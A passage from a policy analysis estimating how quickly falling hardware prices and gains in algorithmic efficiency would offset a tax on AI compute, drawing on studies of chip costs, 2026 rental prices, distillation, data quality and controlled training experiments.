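To keep the fee at a quarter of the chip's price, the government would have had to raise it 5.5-fold. Keeping the fee per operation constant would have required a 200-fold increase, to $400,000 on a $44,000 chip. A fee not adjusted for inflation would have fallen even further short.

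Between 2016 and 2025, chips became about 80% faster and 21% more expensive each year. A legislator who compared the fee only with the price of a chip would miss most of the fee's decline relative to computing power.

### What chip prices leave out

Epoch's figures use the peak speeds on chip makers' specification sheets. A well-optimized training run usually reaches 35% to 50% of peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. This gap affects the trend only if it changes over time. If developers got 40% of peak from their old chips and 30% from the new ones three years later, a gain of 49% a year at peak speeds would be about 35% a year in practice.

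Number formats can also distort the trend. A developer who learns to train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones can roughly halve the chip time for a run, but the chip's score stays the same, so the trend misses the saving. (A tax per operation would also stay the same for that run, so it would roughly double relative to the cost of the chip time.) The trend overstates the gain when a chip reaches its top score only in a format with too few bits for training.

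Counting operations can understate progress in hardware for running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate from November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends more on memory and communication between chips than on the number of operations. Some of this gain should carry over to training, since developers now train models partly by having them attempt tasks and generate long answers.

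Chips also need servers, networks, buildings and power. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning it. Epoch AI's estimate for its database of large data centers is higher, at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. So hardware is roughly 60% to 70% of the cost of computing.

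The other costs slow the overall decline if they fall more slowly than the cost of servers. Buildings, cooling and power equipment depend mostly on how much electricity the chips draw, so they get cheaper per operation as chips become more energy-efficient. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips had doubled every two years, and its more recent overview, *AI energy use*, gives the same 40% a year. If servers improve by 49% a year and everything else by 40%, the cost of an operation falls by a factor of 1.45 a year. If everything else didn't improve at all, the factor would be 1.25 in the first year and lower after that.

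A tax on hardware alone applies to only part of these costs. If servers are 60% of the cost of computing, a 25% tax on them raises that cost by 15%. Better chips and algorithms together would offset the increase in a little over a month.

Electricity is a much smaller share of the cost. In a cost model by Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt data center costs about $8.5 billion a year, including hardware depreciation. The model's assumptions about usage and power prices imply an electricity bill of about $590 million, or 7% of that total.

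The earlier example of an $8.3 million training run gives a similar result. It took 4.2 million chip-hours. An H100 is rated at about 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. On those figures, the run would use 7.3 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $610,000 at the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

If electricity were 7% of the cost, instead of the 4% in the earlier illustration, falling costs would cancel out a 50% tax on electricity in eight days instead of five.

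The cost model is more sensitive to how long the hardware lasts. The annual cost is about $13 billion if servers last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. A developer can therefore cut its costs by running old chips longer, without buying better chips or paying a tax on new ones.

### Rising prices in 2026

These trends cover the period up to 2025. In 2026, AI computing became more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40% for a chip that had been on sale for years. Most people in the market had expected the price to fall, because the newer Blackwell chips were much cheaper per operation.

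Rents for AI chips kept rising. Between May and November 2026, the price of the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose 28% for immediate rental, 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month contracts, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* (December 4, 2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive said on the company's November earnings call that customers were renewing leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026).

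Estimates of rental prices depend on what is measured. In mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That gap is as large as the B200's price increase over half a year, so a government that tied a tax to rental prices would have to choose its index carefully.

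SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to demand from AI agents and from image and video generation, along with expensive memory. In early 2026, contract prices for two common types of server memory were on track to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their parts costs had risen, and some data-center operators delayed or abandoned projects, which left even less computing to rent.

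Memory prices also affect the chips themselves. The high-bandwidth memory inside AI chips accounted for 63% of their component costs by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch's finance page. The market researcher TrendForce forecast that server memory prices would rise another 13% to 18% in the third quarter and keep rising through the second half of 2027, according to Akash Network, a company with an interest in promoting rented computing.

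Epoch's figure of 49% reflects none of this, because its data end in 2025 and it gives every chip except the H100 a single price for the whole period. Better technology lowers the cost of producing computation, but the price also depends on demand. New factories and data centers take years to build, so demand can grow faster than supply. When it does, owners of existing chips can charge more for them, and each operation on those chips gets more expensive.

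For a developer who rents, the hardware factor then drops below 1. The next table assumes that B200 rents keep rising at the pace of May to November 2026 and that algorithms still improve threefold a year.

| Hardware price trend | Hardware factor per year | Offset time of a 25% tax | Offset time of a 100% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases, 2023 to 2025 | 1.49 | 1.8 months | 5.6 months |
| B200 on 24-month contracts | 0.77 | 3.2 months | 9.9 months |
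| B200 on 12-month contracts | 0.67 | 3.8 months | 11.9 months |
| B200 for immediate rental | 0.61 | 4.4 months | 13.8 months |

So a shortage can more than double the offset time. Without algorithmic progress, rising rents would add to the tax instead of offsetting it. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, the cost of training to a fixed ability would still fall by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.3 a year, even in this shortage.

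These longer times probably won't last. The smaller increase on two-year contracts suggests that renters expect the shortage to ease, and prices could then fall faster than the long-run trend. If the price of a one-year H100 contract fell from $2.35 back to $1.70, the drop would offset a 38% tax. The increase may also affect the largest developers later, since SemiAnalysis finds that they mostly rent on four- and five-year contracts.

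Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the largest cloud companies brought Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell needed. Nvidia plans further generations for 2027 and 2028. If buyers switch to new chips as they did in 2025, performance per dollar could jump again. However, Akash Network cites press reports that Nvidia systems shipping in early 2027 will cost 15% to 17% more, which would cancel out four to five months of the usual hardware progress.

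A shortage also makes sellers more likely to absorb much of a tax, because buyers competing for every available chip have already pushed the price to about the most they will pay. A worldwide tax would then reduce sellers' profits from the shortage without reducing the number of chips in use, at least until lower profits discouraged companies from adding capacity. A tax in one country could still shift chips to buyers in other countries. The offset times in the table assume that developers pay the whole tax, so during a shortage they overstate how much a tax would slow training.

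## Estimates of algorithmic efficiency from past models

The offset times for the 2026 shortage all depend on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. This assumption affects the results more than chip prices do and is much less certain. Researchers can look up chip prices and specifications, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency from existing models because nobody sells it separately. For each model, they need the release date, a measure of ability and the training compute, which developers often keep secret.

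### Two ways to measure it

In the simpler method, a researcher picks a test score and finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. Plotting these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates gives a line whose slope is the yearly gain in efficiency.

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency depend heavily on the score that models must reach. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, a gain of about threefold a year. At 84%, it halved every 5.4 months. At 88%, it halved every three weeks, which would be a gain of about 250,000-fold a year if that pace held, though only the newest models had reached that score.

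The second method fits one equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used it to arrive at the threefold figure. They collected more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use over 200 of them. Each model had a loss L, which measures how badly it predicts a standard set of texts. The other data were its number of parameters N, the size of its training dataset D and its publication date Y. In simplified form, their equation is

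L = A / (N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

This is a standard formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow, with constants A, B, α and β, plus two exponentials that represent better algorithms. Each year after the starting date Y₀, the exponentials multiply the effective number of parameters by e^a and the effective amount of data by e^b. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is s = e^(a + b).

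Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3). A later calculation with updated data gave the same central estimate but a wider interval, 1.5 to 64, according to a February 2026 review in Epoch AI's newsletter by Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors.

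The figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

### Are all laboratories equally good?

This equation makes efficiency depend only on the date, so it assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms and data in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories differ in both, and that this can bias the result in either direction. The bias arises because each laboratory chooses how much data and compute to use after seeing how good its algorithms are in smaller experiments.

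If a laboratory with excellent algorithms can beat its rivals using a small dataset, it may not use a large one. Models trained on little data then do surprisingly well, so the equation underestimates how much data helps and attributes too much of the improvement over the years to algorithms. If the best laboratories instead use the largest datasets, the bias is reversed and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low.

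Whitfill found one sign that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate is too high. The exponent β, which describes how quickly more data reduces the loss, is about 0.04 in their fit but about 0.37 in experiments that hold algorithms fixed. The estimated growth rate of data efficiency has β in the denominator, so on a first pass that rate is about nine times too high. If the growth rate for the whole estimate were divided by nine, the yearly efficiency factor would fall from 3 to 1.13, the ninth root of 3. A 100% tax would then cause a lag of almost 16 months at a fixed budget, compared with 5.5 months at s = 3.

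Whitfill warns against taking the factor of nine literally, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill also ran simulations using the study's real dataset sizes and dates, with a true growth rate of 45% a year. The equation estimated growth at 93% when laboratories with better algorithms tended to use less data (a correlation of −0.5), and at 16.5% when they tended to use more (+0.5). The size of the error depends on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

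Anson Ho accepts in his review that the objection is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks efficiency improves several-fold a year, because different approaches all give that result. This only partly answers Whitfill's objection, which applies to almost any study that relies on past models. Whitfill doesn't seem to believe the gain is only 13% a year either, since Whitfill, Snodin and Becker later estimated it at about threefold, with an interval of 2 to 40. Settling the question would require experiments in which researchers control both the algorithms and the compute.

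### One dataset, many answers

Older studies measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to what they can do. More practical tests have a different problem. Models soon score close to 100% on them, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a common scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty, and then related ability C to training compute F:

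C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much ability extra compute adds, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Estimating k required models that differ in compute but share the same algorithms and data. Enough data was available for three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain was a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

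Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in k have large effects on the estimated gain. The first two Llama families give gains of 5× and 4× a year. The third has a k of 0.12 and gives 20×. Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why the third family differs and are suspicious of it, but they had no strong reason to leave it out.

They also tried other ways of analyzing the data:

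| Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the Llama families, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| k from the Llama families, models with the best algorithms and data | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| k from all models with known compute, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| One regression of ability on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Least compute that reaches a fixed ability | 10 (median) | 2 to 400 |

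The estimate of 2.7 is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so in a comparison across all models, some of the gains from better algorithms look like gains from compute. The two effects are also hard to separate with the single regression.

The fixed-ability method can mislead when it is applied to only two models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute. This difference shows only that xAI used far more compute than it needed to, but treating it as a trend would imply a fivefold efficiency gain in a month, or a gain of about 240 million times (5¹²) in a year.

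### Catching up and moving ahead

Catch-up efficiency gains reduce the compute that companies need to match an existing model's ability. Frontier efficiency gains let the leading developers reach new levels of ability with the compute they have.

Catch-up gains are easier to measure than frontier gains because models that match earlier ones with less compute already exist. Measuring frontier gains requires knowing how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach today's abilities, but nobody has trained models that capable with those methods. Statistical studies try to estimate this amount by extrapolating from smaller models.

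*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that averages ten common tests, then drew a trend line for each of 12 scores on the index. The median catch-up gain was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the trend lines Scher trusted was 57-fold, rounded to 60× in the title.

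Each line is based on only two to eight models, and the gains range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest comes from the line for a score of 45, which begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same range with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Without that line, Scher's weighted average would drop from 57-fold to about 25-fold, so the median of 16-fold is safer to use.

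Errors in the compute estimates tend to push the result up. The method picks the model that used the least compute, so a model with underestimated compute is likely to end up on the line. An early version of the analysis showed gains of around 200-fold because of mistaken entries in Epoch AI's database, which Scher then corrected.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* study, argued in the comments that the results came mainly from two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Scher removed both and again got a median of 16, with a weighted average of 44. Shah withdrew the claim but still thought the method unreliable, because its results vary widely with choices that shouldn't matter much. Shah agreed that threefold is too low an estimate of catch-up gains.

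Scher's and Shah's forecasts were also closer to each other than one would expect from their argument. In September 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored about 66 on the index after 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations of training. Scher predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute, and Shah predicted about a thirteenth.

Scher also compared two models from one developer, Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on tests and needed roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year. Comparing models from the same developer avoids some of the differences between laboratories that worry Whitfill, but this estimate rests on a single pair.

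Catching up is faster partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's training, so their estimates leave out the compute used to train the large one.

Ho, Denain and colleagues left the distilled models they could identify out of their main analysis for this reason. Scher considers that a mistake for catch-up gains, because a follower can learn from an existing model unless its owner prevents it. The two positions are compatible, because a company trying to build the most capable model has no better model to copy. It can still distill its own models, and Anson Ho thinks that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. Including distilled models changed Ho, Denain and colleagues' main estimate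 only from 6 to 5.

The effect of a tax meant to slow the leading developers depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves at the frontier. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and spending on training keeps tripling annually, a 100% tax delays the frontier by 2.5 months, compared with 3.2 months if efficiency improves threefold.

Catch-up gains matter if the aim is to keep an existing ability expensive, for example so that small groups cannot afford to build a model that helps design weapons. Suppose such a model costs $100 million to train today and becomes a serious danger once anyone with $1 million can match it. If hardware improves 1.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, the cost falls to $1 million in about three years. With Scher's overall guess of a 20-fold catch-up gain instead, it takes 16 months. A 100% tax would add 5.5 months in the first case and 2.4 months in the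 second. Keeping the cost at $100 million for one year would require a tax of 350% in the first case and 2,900% in the second.

Distillation weakens the tax further. Under a per-operation tax, a follower that needs 3% of the original compute owes 3% of the original tax. Distillation requires access to the larger model, and a compute tax doesn't affect that access. Developers can restrict it themselves, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI employees' use of its Claude models.

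### The cost of running models

Some of the most widely quoted figures for falling AI costs are for running models, which can get cheaper without training getting cheaper. The compute needed to generate each token depends mainly on the number of parameters, not on the amount of training data. A developer who halves a model's size and trains it on twice as much text spends the same on training and about half as much on each token it generates.

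Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated this cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest market price per token. For the most cost-effective models, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

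Part of the price decline came from competition and better chips. To isolate the effect of algorithms, the estimate used only open-weight models, which any company can download and host, so their prices should stay close to costs. Dividing the decline in these prices by the fall in hardware prices left a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about threefold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) attributes the fall in running costs mostly to distillation, in which small models learn from the largest ones. As the largest models improve, so do the small ones, which can then reach scores that used to require a big model. This does not imply that the largest models have become cheaper to train, so the fall in running costs does not independently confirm the threefold gain in training.

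The running-cost figures do apply to a tax on tokens. If the price of a given result falls 5- to 10-fold a year, the decline offsets a 25% token tax in five to seven weeks. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the newest and most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

### Training to the test and missing post-training

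All the estimates that rely on test scores are too high if developers have tuned their models to the tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing tests that AI companies had reported results for with tests that no company had. They used only tests from 2024 onward, so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. Models appeared more capable on the reported tests by 0.12 units, on a scale where the frontier rises 0.55 units a year, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

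An advantage of 0.12 units of ability from tuning to tests would still matter if it were real. With k at 0.168, it would be worth a factor of 2 in compute. If developers had gained it within a single year, it would cut that year's apparent sixfold gain to threefold. Anson Ho replies that tuning to tests should make people only slightly more sceptical, because models also improve somewhat on tasks outside the tests.

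Missing data on post-training is a bigger problem, and it could push the estimates either way. If researchers leave out post-training compute but use the finished model's scores, they overstate efficiency. Scher thinks this error is usually small, because post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the great majority of the models in the data, though not for Grok 4. Heavy post-training may also be becoming more common. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model for GPT-5, and used less training compute in total than for GPT-4.5.

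Studies of pre-training alone don't count the gains from post-training. Anson Ho's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought about a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. It also cites Anthropic's estimate that post-training efficiency improves threefold a year, which Anthropic describes as informal and does not explain. If pre-training and post-training each improved threefold, the combined gain would be ninefold.

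Reasoning models also shift costs from training to use. They write out many intermediate steps before answering, so they can score higher without more training. The smaller Qwen model in Scher's comparison cost more to run than the larger one because it used many more tokens. Shah objected that in such cases training compute no longer measures the full cost of an ability. Scher answered that running a model on a dangerous task is cheap anyway, citing experiments in which each successful cyberattack cost about $24. Shah replied that running costs do matter for ordinary paid work. Unlike a tax on training alone, a tax on all operations would collect some revenue when people use these models.

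### A best guess and its range

Anson Ho made the guess mentioned earlier of a tenfold yearly gain, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. It covers all training, including post-training, and Ho says it might change from one day to the next. Other forecasters give similar estimates. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland found that most estimates of the yearly gain at a fixed level of performance were between 2.5-fold and 3.5-fold, and settled on 6.3-fold overall.

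The table gives the offset time of a 100% tax at each central value, with hardware improving 1.5-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain (range) | Offset time of a 100% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 (1.5 to 64) | 5.5 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6 (1 to 50) | 3.8 months |
| Lifland's guess | Overall progress | 6.3 | 3.7 months |
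| Anson Ho's guess, in Epoch AI's newsletter | All training | 10 (2 to 50) | 3.1 months |
| Scher, median line | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16 | 2.6 months |
| Scher's overall guess | Catching up | 20 (2 to 200) | 2.4 months |

Even Ho finds a tenfold annual gain hard to reconcile with the visible changes in AI models. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. At tenfold a year, its methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' designs are not that different. Better training data probably explains much of the gain. Some of it may also come from a few older inventions whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* takes this explanation from experimental work.

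A comparison in dollars points to a lower figure. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI roughly $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, a small open project called nanochat matched its performance on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses this comparison to check claims of rapid progress. The cost fell by a factor of about 600, or 2.5 a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. If hardware improved by 30% a year, as the post assumes, everything else improved by a factor of 1.9 a year. When costs fall by a factor of 2.5 a year, they offset a 100% tax in about nine months.

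The GPT-2 comparison is probably the most concrete evidence available, because it uses the actual costs of two training runs. But GPT-2 was a weak model by current standards, and costs may fall faster for more capable models. Gundlach and colleagues found that pattern in the cost of running models, which fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on one science test and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

According to the same post, multiplying a hardware factor by an algorithmic one can count some gains twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. The post suggests that this figure probably includes engineering work that merely lets developers get the promised speed out of new chips. If so, the hardware factor already includes that gain.

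For a constant percentage tax, the uncertainty matters less than the range of 2 to 50 suggests, because the offset time depends on the logarithm of s. Falling costs cancel a 25% tax in 2.4 months if s is 2 and in 19 days if s is 50. At a fixed budget, a one-year lag requires a tax rate of 200% if s is 2 and 7,400% if s is 50.

Work from later in 2026 has not narrowed the range. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues list estimates of the yearly gain running from 1.5, for small pre-training runs, to 10, and use 3 in their own calculation. They count the growth of efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in their field, because estimates of training compute for models released after 2024 are uncertain. They ask the companies to publish the figures.

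Algorithmic efficiency may also be growing faster than before, in which case studies of older models understate its current growth. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the ability of the best models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, though their data don't show how much of the change was due to algorithms. Globaia reports that METR, in a November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic, estimated that progress there had about doubled in speed. If the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency also doubled, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the offset time of a 100% tax would fall from 5.5 months to 3.2. METR cautioned that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

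## Experiments on where efficiency gains come from

A compute tax could slow algorithmic progress, because finding better algorithms takes a lot of computing. Most of the offset times so far were calculated as if it would not. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the other 90% went into experiments. If that is right, a tax on all operations would fall mainly on research.

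A tax could slow algorithmic progress in two ways. Some inventions save little compute in small models and a great deal in large ones, so a developer that shrinks its training run loses part of the saving. Other inventions take a lot of compute to find or test. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas that look good at small scale disappoint at large scale, according to Anson Ho's review in Epoch AI's newsletter.

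Controlled experiments can measure these effects better than records of past models can, because researchers train the models themselves and change one ingredient at a time.

### Savings that grow with the size of the run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. That estimate comes from the study of past models that found a gain of roughly threefold a year.

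The researchers started with a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and undid recent improvements one by one. A newer way of encoding the order of tokens made training 1.44 times as efficient, and a newer formula inside the network made it 1.17 times as efficient. Better schedules for adjusting the learning rate improved efficiency by less than 5%. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four of the improvements gives a 3.4-fold gain, but undoing all four at once reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.3.

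Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. By contrast, transformers with and without the recent refinements improved at nearly the same rate as they grew.

A second change whose effect depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Developers who followed a rule from 2020 put too much compute into model size. Under a 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, they increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the correction matters more in very large training runs.

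Extending both results to 2 × 10²³ operations, their estimate of the frontier in 2025, gives a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. The two scale-dependent changes account for 91% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of new algorithms came from two old ones, whose benefit grew with compute. The efficiency of ever-larger modern transformers rises 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't rise when measured against a plain transformer.

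The weak point is the extrapolation to frontier models, which use at least five orders of magnitude more compute than any model the team trained. The LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ operations and the transformer runs below 10¹⁸. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might have narrowed their gap with transformers. Anson Ho adds that AI models improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent inventions can't explain.

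If the pattern does hold at the frontier, a tax causes a longer lag there. In the small experiments, the transformer's advantage grew about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, if a 100% tax halves a developer's compute, the developer's effective compute falls by a factor of about 2.7 instead of 2. With effective compute growing 13.5-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation, the lag is 4.5 months instead of 3.2. If all algorithmic gains came from scale, the lag would be 5.5 months, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

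The change is bigger for a developer that only wants to match an existing ability, because it trains at a modest size and gets none of the extra savings that come from growth. Cunningham and colleagues put Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of efficiency gains for small models at 1.5-fold a year. If hardware also improves 1.5-fold a year, the combined gains take 10.3 months to offset a 100% tax, almost twice as long as with threefold efficiency gains.

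Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scale because they could see compute growing. This explanation is less encouraging for anyone who favors a tax, because a tax that made compute scarce would give researchers more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs. Past experiments wouldn't reveal how many of those exist.

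### Gains that need no extra compute

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago sort inventions by comparing each with its predecessor at two levels of compute. They call an invention compute-independent if the gain is similar at both levels, and compute-dependent if the gain is small or negative at the lower level and large at the higher one.

From published results, they estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 20 to 50. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, cut it by a factor of 7 to 11. They class both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent inventions on their list typically cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.7.

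They then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one invention at a time. Each gain in the table is the factor by which the invention reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss, so a value below 1 means it made training less efficient.

| Invention | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (keeps signals in the network at a steady size) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
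| Rotary embeddings (encode the order of tokens) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster attention program | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compares fewer pairs of tokens) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress without stopping it. Their experiments give better evidence that progress would continue than that it would slow. Three inventions together cut training compute by a factor of 3.5 in a model that almost any research group could afford to train. But the evidence that other inventions need large scale is weak. The larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one, and neither compute-dependent design beat the baseline at either size. The team didn't train a mixture of experts, and its estimate for the transformer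 comes from published results.

The gains reported for the compute-dependent designs in the larger model are puzzling. Both designs finished with a lower loss than the baseline, so their gains should have been at least 1 under the paper's own definition. The compute-independent gains also depended on scale, as the combined saving fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. Gundlach and colleagues found even smaller gains from such refinements, so inventions of this kind probably can't sustain a threefold gain every year by themselves. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

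### Better data

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that developers have gained more from better text than from better algorithms. Anson Ho finds this plausible, partly because companies pay so much for data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

A 2026 post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, describes an experiment that separates the effect of newer data from that of newer model recipes. The team took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models using combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data had reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

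Using the latest data and recipe together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. If the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold, so the two kinds of progress seem to overlap. However, the team found little sign of interaction when it compared scores at a single compute budget.

At the earlier example's chip speed and price of $2 an hour, a run of 10¹⁹ operations costs about $14, and a 100% tax would add another $14. No plausible compute tax would discourage someone from testing a text filter at that scale. A compute tax also wouldn't apply to the fees developers pay human experts to write training material, so it would make that material cheaper relative to a longer training run.

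The result may not hold for frontier models. The team points out that small models have little capacity and benefit most from carefully chosen text, while a large model may learn more from a bigger and messier collection. Most of the collections are selections from the same crawl of the web, and developers can't keep refining it forever. They can generate new text with AI models, but a tax on all operations would apply to the compute this takes.

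### AI systems that choose experiments

Researchers who learn more from each experiment need less compute to make the same progress. AI systems are quickly getting better at this. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models' "experimental research taste", which is how well they design experiments and interpret the results.

The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks of the kind AI developers work on, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, the same one in every trial, writes all the experiment code, runs it and reports back. The model then decides what to try next. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip or 120 hours overall.

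Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same agent and the same limits. They compared each model with the best human attempt. If the human needed 20 chip-hours to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every three months (1.7 to 5 months) since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

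A 100% tax halves the number of experiments a research budget can buy. On these tasks, a team that gave its experiments to Opus 5.5 instead of the best human would more than offset that loss, but it would gain just as much from the switch without the tax.

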